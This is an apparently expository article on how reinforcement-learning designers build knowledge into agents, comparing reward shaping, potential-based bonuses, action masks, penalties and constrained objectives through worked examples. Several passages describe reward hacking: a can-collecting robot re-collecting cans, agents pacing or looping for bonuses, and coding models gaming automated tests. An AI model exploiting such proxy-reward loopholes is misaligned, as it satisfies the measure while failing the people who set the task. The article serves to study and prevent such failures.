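# Changing the Reward or Restricting the Choices: Two Ways a Designer's Knowledge Biases a Learning Agent

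## Two places to put what the designer knows

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions earn the most reward, a numerical score. A designer supplies the reward and the list of actions, but usually knows more about the task, such as which routes are dead ends, which buttons do nothing, and which halfway points a good solution passes through. Learning without any of this knowledge can be very slow. To build some of it in, the designer can change the reward so that behaviour they expect to work scores higher, or remove choices so that the agent never tries behaviour they expect to fail. Either method may speed up learning if the designer is right. The two differ in what else they change, and the difference matters most when the reward is not quite what the designer meant.

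### A robot that collects cans

The field's standard textbook, *Reinforcement Learning* by Sutton and Barto (2018), has a simple example that illustrates all the basic terms. Its chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* describes a mobile robot that collects empty soda cans in an office and runs on a rechargeable battery. A Markov decision process describes such a task mathematically. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions for each state, the probabilities that an action leads from one state to another, the rewards for each step, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. "Markov" refers to the assumption that the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action, so the state has to contain everything about the past that still matters.

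The robot has two states, battery high and battery low. It can search for cans, wait for somebody to bring one, or drive home to recharge. Each can earns a reward of 1. If the robot searches on a low battery, the battery may run flat, and then somebody has to rescue the robot, which gives a reward of −3.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. "Search when the battery is high, recharge when it is low" is a policy, and so is tossing a coin. The return of a policy π, written J(π), is the discounted sum of rewards that the policy can expect to collect:

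J(π) = E[R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …]

With γ = 0.9, a can on the first step counts for 1 and a can on the tenth step for about 0.39. An optimal policy is one with the highest return.

For example, suppose a successful step of searching yields two cans on average and a step of waiting yields one. A high battery stays high after a search 80% of the time, and a low battery lasts through a search 60% of the time. Starting from a high battery with γ = 0.9, a robot that always waits has a return of 10, and a robot that always searches gets about 14.4, including the effect of rescues. Searching when the battery is high and recharging when it is low gets about 16.9, and no other policy does better.

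The discussion so far takes the reward for granted. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023) distinguish the true reward, by which the designer would judge performance, from the proxy reward, which the designer writes for the learning algorithm and on which the agent trains. The two can coincide, and they often do in a board game with a clear winner.

In an office they probably would not. If the proxy gives one point for each can that lands in the robot's bin, the robot could tip out its bin and collect the same cans again, or take half-full cans from people's desks. Both are loopholes, behaviours that score well on the proxy reward and badly on the true one. Sutton and Barto warn that learning agents can find unexpected ways of obtaining reward, some undesirable or dangerous, and they treat this as a problem of optimization in general. The usual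 name for it is reward hacking.

### A bonus for getting closer

Suppose the robot now has a map, so that its state includes its own location and that of the nearest can. A robot that starts by driving at random may take a long time to pick up its first can, and until then its rewards don't distinguish useful steps from useless ones. This problem is called sparse reward. A designer who knows that picking up a can requires driving to it might add a small bonus for every step that brings the robot closer.

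Murphy (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning*, an overview of the field, writes the shaped reward as r′ = r + F, where r is the original reward and F is the added term. Murphy notes that F can in general change which policy is optimal, and gives the example of a soccer-playing agent that gets a bonus for touching the ball and might learn to touch it repeatedly instead of trying to win. Similarly, if the can robot gets a bonus for approaching a can and no penalty for backing away, it can gain reward by driving back and forth in front of one can. Whether this yields more reward than collecting cans depends on the size of the bonus and on γ.

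The timing of a bonus also matters. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026), a paper on rewards written by language models, points out that a bonus given only once cannot accumulate in this way, though it may still change which behaviour is optimal. Bonuses given at every step are riskier in tasks that end, because they can give the agent a reason to delay the ending. An incentive distortion is a change in which behaviour is optimal, caused by a change in the reward. Potential-based shaping, one family of bonuses, has a form that rules this out. A penalty is also a change to the reward, since it attaches a negative reward to an action that remains possible.

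### A shorter list of actions

The can robot also illustrates the other method. *Finite Markov Decision Processes* leaves "recharge" out of the list of actions when the battery is high, because recharging then would always be foolish. With the numbers above, this restriction doesn't lower the return, since the best policy never recharges a high battery. If the designer removed recharging altogether, the best remaining policy would be to search all the time, and the return would drop from 16.9 to 14.4 even though the reward would be the same.

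That is the formal difference between the two methods. Let Π be the permitted set, the policies left to the agent, and let J_R be the return under reward R. The agent's problem is to find

the π in Π that makes J_R(π) largest.

A shaped reward replaces the reward R with R + F and leaves the policy set Π unchanged, so it can reorder the policies. A feasible-set restriction leaves R unchanged and replaces Π with a smaller set, which removes some policies and keeps the order of the rest.

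A designer can use the same piece of knowledge to change the reward or to restrict the agent's choices. Syed (2026), in *The Mechanism Matters*, describes a small grid world where the agent has to fetch a key, open a door and reach a goal. A designer who knows that keys open doors can reward progress towards the open door, or disable the "toggle" action unless the agent is facing a door. In another version, Syed adds the fact to what the agent observes, which changes neither the reward nor the choices.

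Restrictions take several forms:

- **Action masks.** A rule gives forbidden actions zero probability in a given state, as with recharging a high battery or toggling when there is no door.
- **Removed, merged or discretized actions.** The designer deletes buttons, makes one action stand for a combination of several, or replaces a continuous control such as steering with a few fixed settings.
- **A limited policy class.** Every action stays available, but the agent can only represent some of the rules for choosing among them.
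- **A fixed base controller.** A controller that the designer built in advance proposes each movement, and the agent may only correct it.

Researchers working with video games change the list of actions so routinely that they often don't mention it. *Action Space Shaping in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Kanervisto, Scheller and Hautamäki, 2020) named the practice by analogy with reward shaping and collected examples. The shooter game Doom has 38 buttons and five continuous controls; the winner of one track of a Doom competition cut these to six actions. Entrants in a Minecraft contest removed "sneak", let the camera turn only at a fixed rate, and in some cases held the "attack" button down permanently so that the agent would learn to gather resources. The paper adds that removing actions requires knowledge of the game and may limit what the agent can do.

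A designer can also merge actions over time into an "option", a ready-made course of action lasting many steps, such as driving to the door. Sutton and Barto observe that a planner limited to a few options finds the best policy those options allow, perhaps much faster, but that policy may not be optimal overall.

A limited policy class is harder to picture because it doesn't ban any action. Sutton and Barto give an example in which an agent receives a reward of −1 for each step it takes in a short corridor until it reaches the exit. In the middle of the corridor, the effects of left and right are swapped, and the agent cannot tell the positions apart. Its best policy is to choose right with a probability of about 0.59, which gets it out in fewer than twelve steps on average. A common type of learning method must choose the same action nearly all the time, and the better of its two policies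 takes more than 44 steps on average. Both actions are always available to that method, but it cannot mix them evenly enough.

A base controller restricts the agent's choices only if the learned correction to it is limited in size. In *Residual Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control*, Johannink, Bahl and colleagues (2018) had a robot arm insert a block between two others without knocking them over. The arm's command was the sum of a hand-designed controller and a learned correction, u = π_H + π_θ. The controller handled the movement towards the gap, which engineers know how to program, and the learner handled contact and friction, which are hard to model. When planning a test with a biased controller, they remark that the learner can simply counteract the bias. If the correction can be any size, the sum can be any command, so the base controller gives the learner a head start but doesn't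 restrict it.

Adding a learned correction to a base controller becomes a restriction once the designer limits the size of the correction. With a bound B, the agent can only choose commands within B of the base controller's output. Robotics papers now make such limits explicit. *Intrinsic Robot Rewarding* (2026) describes plans to add a learned correction with a fixed bound to a controller trained by imitation, and *Res-HIL* (2026), a paper on robot hands, lists bounded corrections among the established variants of the method.

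### What to achieve, and how

Sutton and Barto give firm advice about one of these places, the reward, which they say is for communicating "what you want achieved, not how you want it achieved." In their example, a chess program should be rewarded for winning, not for taking pieces or controlling the centre of the board, because it might otherwise find a way to take pieces while losing the game.

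The knowledge that taking pieces tends to help has to go somewhere, and a footnote to the maxim gives two better places for it, the initial policy and the initial value function. A value function is the agent's estimate of the return it can expect from each state. In a later chapter Sutton and Barto show how to build a guess into it:

v̂(s) = w·x(s) + v₀(s)

Here v₀ is the designer's guess, x(s) is a list of features of the state, and w is a set of weights that the agent adjusts as it learns. If the weights start at zero, the agent begins with the designer's guess and corrects it from experience. They caution that this will not always make learning faster.

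Both places hold a first guess, which changes where learning starts without changing the reward or restricting the agent's choices. So the maxim gives a reason to keep "how" out of the reward, but removing actions needs a further argument. Elsewhere, the textbook does describe restriction favorably. It calls the form of the policy a good place for prior knowledge in some cases, and it lists hard constraints among the ways engineers have reduced the risks of optimization.

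The line between "what" and "how" is also less sharp than the maxim implies. In another of the textbook's examples, a robot arm that picks up and places objects receives a small penalty for jerky motion. The penalty is part of the goal if the designer wants smooth motion for its own sake, but if the designer only supposes that smooth arms drop fewer things, it is advice about method and the maxim would exclude it.

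Booth and colleagues, who also studied how experts design rewards, say that designers seldom follow the maxim, because a reward for success alone is often too sparse to learn from. They point out that Sutton and Barto break it themselves, with a bonus that encourages one of the book's agents to explore. The textbook also contains a serious argument against the maxim. An agent with limited time, computing power and information may get closer to the designer's goal by pursuing a different one. Sutton and Barto compare this to evolution, which gave animals a liking for certain tastes because they can't measure nutrition directly. On this view, a well-chosen bonus makes up for the learner's weaknesses, and a designer who refuses on principle to use one may end up with a worse robot.

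### What a restriction leaves in place

Restriction is attractive because it adds nothing to the reward, so there is no new bonus to exploit, but it doesn't repair the reward either. The can robot described earlier tips out its bin to collect the same cans twice. The designer could change the reward so that cans it has already collected earn less, or restrict the robot so that it can open its bin only at the home base. The restriction closes that loophole completely, but the proxy still gives one point per can in the bin, and the half-full cans are still on the desks. If the robot turns to those, the result is relocation, meaning that optimization has moved from a blocked loophole to one that is still permitted.

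Restricting an agent's choices may avoid misaligned incentives or only relocate them. An optimist would say that a designer who knows the task can shrink the permitted set until maximizing the proxy does no harm. Sceptics would reply that the incentive remains however much the set is pruned, and that a capable learner will find whatever the designer overlooked. Each view could be right for some tasks, depending on which loopholes remain in the permitted set, how much reward they yield compared with doing the task as intended, and whether the agent can find them.

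Mathematical results hold in every task that meets their assumptions, but real tasks may not meet them. Controlled experiments are useful because the researcher writes both the proxy and the true reward and can watch them diverge, usually in a small simulated world. Case reports describe what happened when somebody blocked a particular loophole. They can establish that relocation occurs, but they provide little evidence of how often, because people don't write up the fixes that worked. The most recent evidence comes from language models trained to write and run software. Their proxy reward is often a set of automated tests, and their permitted set depends on which files and commands the developers let them use.

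## What each method does to the best available behaviour

We first assume that the agent always learns the policy with the highest return. Real agents often don't, but the assumption lets us ask which behaviour a method makes best without also asking whether a learner would find it.

### Measuring the loss

Let R be the reward the designer has written, R* the true reward, and J* the return under R*. An agent with a shaped reward chooses from the whole permitted set Π:

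π_F = the π in Π that makes J_{R+F}(π) largest.

A restricted agent keeps the reward R and chooses from a smaller set Π₀ inside Π:

π₀ = the π in Π₀ that makes J_R(π) largest.

The designer cares how these policies do under the true reward, so the loss compares each of them with the best policy in the original set:

loss(π) = (highest J* in Π) − J*(π).

If the designer's reward is exactly right, R equals R* and the loss is zero before any intervention. A restriction keeps the loss at zero if it leaves at least one best policy in the set. Otherwise, the loss is the old maximum return minus the new one. The can robot lost nothing when it was barred from recharging on a high battery, and 2.5 when it was barred from recharging at all. When the reward is correct, a restriction can never raise the best available return, so the only reason to use one is that a real learner may find a good policy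 sooner.

Shaping a correct reward cannot raise the true return of the best policy either, but its loss has a ceiling. Let π* be the best policy under the true reward, and J_F the return from the bonus alone. Since π_F comes out on top under R + F,

J*(π*) + J_F(π*) ≤ J*(π_F) + J_F(π_F),

and so the loss is at most J_F(π_F) − J_F(π*), the extra bonus that π_F collects. A designer who worries about a bonus can make it smaller. A ban has no size to adjust, and its cost depends on how good the next-best policy happens to be.

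With an imperfect proxy, the loss may be above zero from the start, and a restriction can reduce it. The loss of a restricted agent is the sum of two parts:

loss(π₀) = [(highest J* in Π) − (highest J* in Π₀)] + [(highest J* in Π₀) − J*(π₀)].

The first part is the loss from removing good policies. It never falls as the designer removes more policies. The second part is the loss from using the proxy to choose among the policies that remain, and it can rise or fall as the designer removes more of them. It reaches zero when only one policy is left, because the agent then has no choice to make. A restriction helps if it reduces the second part by more than it increases the first.

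### A corridor with two loopholes

An agent stands in a corridor, one step from a goal that gives a reward of 10. Reaching the goal ends the episode (one run of the task). The discount factor γ is 0.9. To help the agent find the goal, the designer adds a bonus b for each step towards it, but no penalty for steps away. The corridor also has a closed door, and the sensor that measures progress wrongly counts every push against the door as a step towards the goal.

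Entering the goal yields 10 + b. If the agent steps away and back forever, it earns the bonus on every second step:

0.9b + 0.9³b + 0.9⁵b + … = 0.9b / (1 − 0.81) = 0.9b / 0.19 ≈ 4.74b.

Pushing the door forever earns the bonus on every step, for a return of b / (1 − 0.9) = 10b. The agent could also pace or push for a while before entering the goal, but the return of such a plan lies between the returns of its parts, so it never beats the better of them.

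| Behaviour | True return | Shaped return, b = 1 | Shaped return, b = 2 | Shaped return, b = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Enter the goal | 10 | 11 | 12 | 13 |
| Step away and back forever | 0 | 4.7 | 9.5 | 14.2 |
| Push the door forever | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 |

With b = 1, the bonus does no harm. Once b exceeds about 1.11, pushing the door becomes the best behaviour, and the loss jumps from 0 to 10.

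Suppose the designer notices the pushing and bans it. With b = 2, the best remaining behaviour is to enter the goal, and the loss falls back to 0. With b = 3, the best remaining behaviour is to pace, so optimization shifts from pushing to pacing and the loss stays at 10. This shift occurs when b is above about 2.68, the value at which pacing and entering have the same shaped return.

The ban can also increase the loss. Suppose that walking wears out the wheels, a true penalty of 0.5 per step that the designer left out of the reward, and that pushing the door causes no wear. Pacing forever then has a true return of −5. With b = 3, banning the door replaces a useless behaviour with a harmful one, and the loss rises by 5.

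If the designer also bans stepping away, the agent can only enter the goal or wait, and the bonus is harmless at any size. The shaped and true rewards rank all the permitted policies in the same order, so the two rewards are unhackable on this small set.

### A bonus that cancels out

The pacing problem has a well-known precedent. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, recounts how Randløv and Alstrøm rewarded a simulated cyclist for progress towards a goal in 1998, and the agent learned to ride in circles and collect the reward again and again. A year later, Ng, Harada and Russell proved that one kind of bonus never has this effect. The designer chooses a function Φ, the potential, which gives each state a number for how promising it looks, and adds

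F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

for each step from a state s to the next state s′. The agent gains when it moves to a more promising state and pays when it moves back.

The proof consists of adding up the bonus over a path s₀, s₁, s₂, … with the usual discounting. The first three steps contribute

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)].

The term γΦ(s₁) appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and so does γ²Φ(s₂). Everything between the two ends cancels, and after T steps the total is

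γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

As T grows, γᵀ shrinks to zero and takes the first term with it. What remains is −Φ(s₀), which depends on where the agent started and on nothing it did afterwards. Averaging over the possible starting states gives, for every policy π,

J_{R+F}(π) = J_R(π) − E[Φ(s₀)].

*Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2022) states the result in terms of returns. Every policy's return shifts by the same constant, so the ranking of policies cannot change.

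In the corridor, a natural potential is −b times the number of steps to the goal. It is −b where the agent stands, −2b one step further back, and 0 at the goal. Entering the goal earns a bonus of b, as before, but stepping away now earns −0.8b and stepping back earns 1.1b. The discounted value of one round trip is −0.8b + 0.9 × 1.1b = 0.19b, and that of an endless series is 0.19b / 0.19 = b. Pushing against the door leaves the agent in place and earns 0.1b each time, which also adds up to b with discounting. Since all three behaviours receive the same total bonus, b, their returns with b = 3 are 13, 3 and 3. Reaching the goal returns 10 more than either alternative, whatever the size of b.

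The potential Φ doesn't have to be accurate for the terms to cancel. The designer can even compute it from the faulty sensor, as long as each reading enters the sum twice, once when the agent arrives in a state and once when it leaves.

Sutton and Barto would put such a hint in the initial value function, and a bonus of this form is closely related to that. In 2003, Wiewiora compared an agent that receives the bonus and starts with all its value estimates at zero with one that receives no bonus and starts with its estimates at Φ. As Bahrpeyma explains, if the agents keep their estimates in tables and have the same experiences, the two tables differ by exactly Φ(s) after every update. If each agent mostly picks the action with the highest estimate, they also behave identically. Potential-based shaping is therefore another way to give the agent an initial guess, which is consistent with its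 having no effect on the final ranking.

It also preserves the faults of the original reward. If the can robot's best policy under R is to tip out its bin, that will still be the best policy after the designer adds a potential-based bonus for driving towards cans. The theorem guarantees that the bonus doesn't change which policy is best, whether or not R rewards the right behaviour.

### Combining the bonus with a restriction

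The shift is the same for every policy in Π, so it is also the same for every policy in any subset of Π. A designer can therefore mask some actions and add a potential-based bonus, and the best permitted policy will be the same as with the mask alone.

A bonus that preserves the optimal policy can still change which behaviour is best once a restriction rules that policy out. In the corridor with b = 1, the plain bonus for each step forward keeps reaching the goal as the best behaviour, but it ranks pushing the door above pacing, though both are worth nothing without the bonus. If a restriction put the goal out of reach, the agent would push the door. A potential-based bonus preserves the ranking of all behaviours, including those that remain when a restriction removes the best one.

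Ng, Harada and Russell stated their theorem for policies that depend on the full state. *Policy Invariance Is Not Learning Invariance* (Khabibullaev and Dandekar, 2026) extends it to agents that see only a small window around themselves. The same argument applies because the terms cancel along every path, however the agent chose its steps.

Ng, Harada and Russell also proved the converse: if the designer knows nothing about how actions lead to states or about the original reward, no other form of bonus is sure to preserve the optimal policy, apart from rescaling. Bahrpeyma cautions that another bonus may still be safe in a particular task. For a task with known dynamics, Skalse and Abate (2024) show in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* that two rewards put all policies in the same order if and only if one can be turned into the other through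 a potential, multiplication by a positive constant, and changes to the reward for particular outcomes that leave the average reward of each action in each state unchanged. More changes are safe when the set of policies is restricted, as in the corridor with both loopholes banned.

Designers often use shaping rewards that are not guaranteed to leave the optimal policy unchanged. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* notes that most shaping in practice is hand-set bonuses for subgoals, such as 0.2 for picking up a key. The rewards that language models wrote for the paper also lacked this guarantee, because the models were not required to use the potential-based form and some of the rewards included penalties for standing still.

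### When the cancellation holds

The proof requires that the policy not influence the starting state. *Preprocessing Reward Functions for Interpretability* (2022) bases the whole result on this condition and adds that the ranking is still preserved in an environment with different dynamics. The condition fails if each episode starts where the last one ended, because a policy could then influence its own −Φ(s₀), and the shift would no longer be the same for every policy.

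The potential also has to be bounded, or the term γᵀΦ(s_T) may not vanish. It is automatically bounded when there are finitely many states. In an endless task with infinitely many states, a potential that grew by a factor of 1/γ at every step would keep this term constant.

Designers are more likely to miss the condition on endings. If an episode stops after N steps, the leftover term is γᴺΦ(s_N), and the agent can influence the final state s_N. Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024), in *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, explain why this breaks the guarantee and credit Grześ (2017) with the remedy of setting the potential to zero whenever an episode ends.

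Without this correction, even a potential that contains no information can change the best behaviour. Suppose the designer of the corridor sets Φ to −20 everywhere, including at the goal. Every step then earns an extra −18 + 20 = 2. Entering the goal is worth 10 + 2 = 12, but staying in the corridor forever is worth more, because 2 per step adds up to 20 after discounting. If the designer sets the potential of the goal to 0, the final step earns an extra 20, so entering is worth 30, compared with 20 for staying.

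Time limits need separate treatment, because an agent that runs out of time has not reached a true end state. Khabibullaev and Dandekar stop episodes after 324 steps with γ = 0.99 and leave the potential of the last state as it is. After discounting, that potential is at most about 4% of the largest potential, so it could change the ranking of two policies only if their returns were close.

The potential may change while the agent is learning. Devlin and Kudenko showed in 2012 that the terms still cancel if each step uses the old potential for the state the agent leaves and the new one for the state it enters. Bahrpeyma points out that software that stores and reuses past steps can break this pairing, for instance by updating only one of the two potentials in a stored step.

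### The best policy and the learned policy

The theorem does not guarantee that a real learner will find the best policy. Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured the difference in nine-by-nine grid worlds where an agent has to find the single gap in a wall or a line of lava. They used one standard learning algorithm with fixed settings and changed only the reward.

Like the bonus in the corridor, one of their bonuses rewarded every reduction in the straight-line distance to the goal and did not penalise moving away. None of the 20 agents trained with it learned either task, and in nearly every test episode they went round in loops. The researchers calculate that pacing endlessly between two neighbouring cells gave a return of about 2.0, which is of the same order as the return for reaching the goal. When the same distances were used in a potential-based bonus, agents on the wall task succeeded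 in 90% of test episodes on average over the course of training, compared with 89% for agents with no bonus.

The form of the bonus therefore determined whether the agent learned, but the guaranteed form brought no improvement on this task. On the lava task, the straight-line potential led agents into the lava more often early in training. With the larger of two fields of view, 53% of episodes in the first 500,000 steps ended in lava, compared with 23% for agents without a bonus. The rule about endings explains why. Potentials in this experiment were negative everywhere except at the end of an episode, so falling into lava raised the potential to zero at once. Halfway along the route, a step into lava earned a bonus of about 0.5, while the best step forward earned about 0.12. Over a whole episode, the discounted bonus is the same whether the agent dies or reaches the goal, so dying is never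 optimal. However, an agent that still moves almost at random learns first from the immediate reward, which favours stepping into the lava.

A potential based on the shortest path through the gap worked better there, with an average success rate of 84%, compared with 56% without a bonus. Yet on the wall task with the smaller field of view, three of ten agents with this accurate potential never learned, while every agent without a bonus did. The researchers tested one explanation for these failures, but the results did not support it. Although they cover only two small tasks and one algorithm, these experiments show that a bonus can keep an agent from finding the best policy even when it leaves that policy unchanged.

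### When the goal is behind the agent

So far the corridor's designer has been right about where the goal is. Now suppose the goal is one step behind the agent, and there is a dead end ahead, where the designer thought the goal was. The designer has already banned pushing the door.

If the designer also bans stepping backwards, the agent can never reach the goal. Its true return is 0 and the loss is 10, all of it in the first part of the sum, which measures the loss from excluding good behaviour. No change to the reward can fix this, because the policy that reaches the goal is no longer in the allowed set.

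With a plain bonus of b for stepping forwards, the agent can still reach the goal, but whether doing so is worth more than collecting bonuses depends on the size of b. Entering the goal is worth 10. Pacing between the starting cell and the dead end earns the bonus on the first step and every second step after that, which is worth b / 0.19, or about 5.26b. With b = 1, pacing is worth 5.3, less than entering the goal, and the loss is 0. With b = 2, pacing is worth 10.5, more than entering the goal, and the loss is 10. A potential-based bonus built on the same mistaken belief has a loss of 0 at any size, though the agent may take a long time to learn that the bonus favours the wrong direction.

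In Mountain Car, a standard test problem, an underpowered car in a valley has to reach the top of the hill on its right, and it can only get there by first rolling back to the left to gather speed. In *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles*, Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues (2015) tried several potentials on this problem, including one that encourages movement to the right, which they describe as flawed by design. They point out that an agent with a poor potential will still find the optimal policy eventually, but more slowly. If a designer turned the same hint into a restriction and permitted only full throttle to the right, the car would never reach the top.

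The average loss from a ban also depends on how often the designer is mistaken. Suppose the agent can see where the goal is, and the goal is behind it in one episode out of five. A ban on stepping backwards then causes an average loss of 2 per episode. If the designer has added the plain bonus with b = 3 and cannot remove it, the ban is still worth having, because without it the agent would pace in every episode and lose 10 each time. With no bonus, or with a potential-based one, there would be no pacing to prevent, so the ban would only cause the average loss of 2.

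## When a penalty and a prohibition amount to the same thing

In the corridor, the designer banned the agent from pushing the door. The designer could instead have penalized each push. These are formally different interventions, but a large enough penalty leads to the same best policy as an outright ban, so the distinction between them is partly one of degree. A limit on how often something may happen can differ in kind from a penalty, because sometimes no fixed penalty has the same effect as the limit.

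### How large the penalty has to be

Suppose a problem has finitely many states and actions, and every reward lies between r_min and r_max. The designer forbids some actions but leaves at least one permitted action in every state. The designer subtracts a penalty C from the reward each time the agent takes a forbidden action, instead of masking those actions.

Suppose the agent takes a forbidden action now. At best, it gets the highest reward on this step and on every later one and never pays the penalty again, so its return is at most

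r_max / (1 − γ) − C.

If it keeps to permitted actions forever, its return is at least r_min / (1 − γ). The forbidden action is therefore worse whenever

C > (r_max − r_min) / (1 − γ).

With a penalty of this size, an optimal agent never takes a forbidden action in any state it reaches. Policies that avoid forbidden actions never incur the penalty, so it doesn't change their returns, and the best of them is also the best policy under a mask.

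The penalty has to exceed ten times the range of rewards when γ = 0.9, and a hundred times when γ = 0.99. A smaller penalty would not be safe for every problem with the same range, because a forbidden action might lead to the highest reward forever while the permitted ones earn the lowest.

Most problems need a much smaller penalty than the formula gives. In the corridor with a bonus of b = 3, rewards range from 0 to 13, so the formula gives a penalty above 130. With a penalty of C per push, pushing the door forever is worth 10(3 − C). The best alternative, pacing, is worth about 14.2, so a penalty of 1.6 is enough. The agent then paces, as it did under the ban, so the penalty also reproduces the relocation. A penalty of 1.5 has no effect on behaviour, because pushing forever is still worth 15.

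The exact threshold is the most the agent could gain by taking a forbidden action once, without penalty, and then going back to the best permitted policy. The designer has to solve the masked problem before calculating it.

Designers often know which outcomes are bad without knowing which actions lead to them. Thomas, Luo and Ma (2022), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future*, give the example of a car that is going too fast to stop before it reaches a pedestrian. By then no permitted action exists, so the penalty has to deter the agent earlier. They assume that the crash comes at most H steps after the point of no return, and that the agent receives −C on every step from then on. In the meantime it may collect the highest reward. The same comparison as before, for tasks without randomness, gives

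C > (r_max − r_min) / γᴴ − r_max.

With rewards between 0 and 1 and γ = 0.9, the penalty has to exceed 1.9 for a delay of 10 steps and 193 for a delay of 50, because discounting shrinks a distant penalty.

If actions have random effects, the agent may be unable to rule out the harm, and the penalty determines how much it will give up to make the harm less likely. Nangue Tasse, Love and colleagues (2023), in *ROSARL*, derive a sufficient size for undiscounted tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal or an unsafe state:

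(r_max − r_min) · D / K.

Here D is the longest time the task can be expected to last, and K measures how much the agent's choices affect its chance of ending safely. The less control the agent has, the larger the penalty must be. Without randomness, a penalty's size is easier to interpret. *Safety-Aware Task Composition for Discrete and Continuous Reinforcement Learning* (2023) describes its penalty multiplier as the number of extra steps the agent may take to go around a bad region.

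### A mask written as a penalty

A language model can write any text, including illegal chess moves. *VAM* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) trains a language model to choose chess moves from a list of allowed moves in its prompt, and a program checks its answer. A move on the list earns its usual score. Any other answer earns −P, for a fixed penalty P, and ends the attempt. *VAM* describes the list as a soft constraint when P is finite. As P grows without limit, the best policy gives zero probability to every move off the list, which makes the list a hard mask.

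A finite penalty can produce the same best policy as a prohibition. When the model makes a single move from each position, −P only has to be lower than the score of the best move on the list. If scores are never negative, any positive penalty is enough.

While the model is learning, it can still write a forbidden move, however large P is. The researchers accept this because they want to train on the model's own choices, without setting any probabilities to zero from outside. They also use the list to direct exploration. If the model has not found the best move in a position, they remove the moves it has already tried from the list and ask it again.

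### The cheapest change to the reward

So far a larger penalty has cost the designer nothing. It might if, for example, the designer pays the agent's rewards out of a budget. Banihashem, Singla and colleagues (2022), in *Admissible Policy Teaching through Reward Design*, study a designer who wants the agent to avoid forbidden actions, perform well, and do so with as small a change to the reward as possible. The designer replaces the reward R with a new reward R′ that minimises

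‖R′ − R‖ − λ · (1 − γ) J_R(π).

The first term is the size of the change to the reward, measured as the square root of the sum of squared changes over all state-action pairs. The second is the agent's performance under the original reward R, weighted by λ. Every deterministic policy whose scaled return under the changed reward R′ is within ε of the best must be admissible, meaning it takes only permitted actions in the states it visits. The agent might choose any of these policies, so π is the one that performs worst under R.

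A large enough penalty on every forbidden action always meets the requirement, but finding the smallest change that does so is much harder. Banihashem and colleagues prove that the problem is NP-hard, so an efficient method that always works is unlikely to exist. The problem remains NP-hard even if performance has no weight and the designer would accept a change many times larger than the minimum, up to a factor that grows almost as fast as the square root of the number of state-action pairs. It is hard because there may be exponentially many admissible policies, and the size of the change depends on which one the designer steers the agent towards.

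The problem is easy when actions affect only the immediate reward. Suppose a forbidden action earns 10 and the permitted one earns 6. Ignoring the margin, a penalty alone must lower the forbidden reward by 4. Lowering the forbidden reward by 2 and raising the permitted one by 2 has the same effect, but the total change, measured as Euclidean distance, is only √(2² + 2²) ≈ 2.8. The smallest effective change is half penalty and half bonus.

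For other problems, Banihashem and colleagues simplify the task by choosing one admissible policy and making it the best by a margin. The resulting reward is always valid, and its objective exceeds the minimum by at most

(ε / μ_min) · √(number of state-action pairs),

where μ_min is the smallest share of discounted time that any deterministic policy spends in a state it visits. They also relate the cost of steering to Δ, the scaled return that an ideal agent would lose under a ban. The cost of the change plus the weighted loss of performance is at least (λ + (1 − γ)/2)Δ and at most (λ + 1/μ_min)Δ, plus the same extra term. If the forbidden actions were worth little, steering the agent away from them is cheap.

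The smallest reward change that rules out forbidden behaviour can lead an agent to act differently than it would with a mask. In one of the paper's grid worlds, a goal worth 50 is off limits and two others are worth 10 and 5. An agent with a mask would head for the goal worth 10. The paper's search method steers the agent to the goal worth 5, because this takes a smaller change to the reward. On the method's objective, where lower is better, this solution scores 3.8, compared with 15.0 for making the best permitted policy optimal. These results are for small problems in which the designer can list every state and the agent plans with a complete model.

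### Limits on an expected total

Some requirements allow a limited amount of something. A delivery robot might be allowed one minor bump a day on average. A constrained Markov decision process describes such a task by adding a cost c for each step and a limit d on its expected total:

make J_R(π) as large as possible, subject to J_c(π) ≤ d.

An action mask corresponds to a cost of 1 for each forbidden action and a limit of zero. The standard way to handle the limit is to put a price λ on each unit of cost, which gives the Lagrangian

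L(π, λ) = J_R(π) − λ(J_c(π) − d).

For a fixed λ, the term λd is constant, so the agent's reward is effectively R − λc, with a penalty of λ per unit of cost. The right λ is the rate at which the agent's best achievable return rises as the limit loosens. This rate depends on the best policy, so the designer doesn't know it in advance.

*Constrained MDPs and the reward hypothesis* (Szepesvári, 2020) shows with a two-state example that even the right penalty may not be enough. An agent starts on the left with probability 0.75 and on the right otherwise, and only its first step counts. On the left it can stay and earn 0 or move right and earn 1. On the right it can only stay, which earns 1. A second score, which must average at least 0, is the same except that moving right earns −1.

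If the agent moves with probability q, its return is 0.25 + 0.75q and its second score is 0.25 − 0.75q. The best q within the limit is 1/3, which gives a return of 0.5. An agent that always moves breaks the limit, and one that never moves earns only 0.25.

If a penalty λ on the second score replaces the limit, moving is worth 1 − λ and staying is worth 0. The agent always moves when λ is below 1 and never moves when λ is above 1. When λ is exactly 1, both choices are worth the same, so nothing in the reward leads the agent to move a third of the time. Szepesvári calls the belief that the right penalty solves the problem the "scalarization fallacy". An ordinary Markov decision process always has an optimal policy that doesn't randomize, so no fixed reward can make randomizing the only optimal choice. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) extends the point to a wider class of goals and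 recasts them as a game in which a second player keeps changing the reward.

Any penalty above the threshold enforces an outright ban, so the designer can set it higher than necessary, and an agent that never takes the banned action doesn't need to randomize. A limit above zero, by contrast, may require both an exact penalty and a policy that randomizes. With n limits, some optimal policy randomizes in at most n states. But as Szepesvári notes, it is hard to justify a self-driving car's decisions by the roll of a die. If policies can't randomize, even checking whether one exists that meets the limits is NP-hard.

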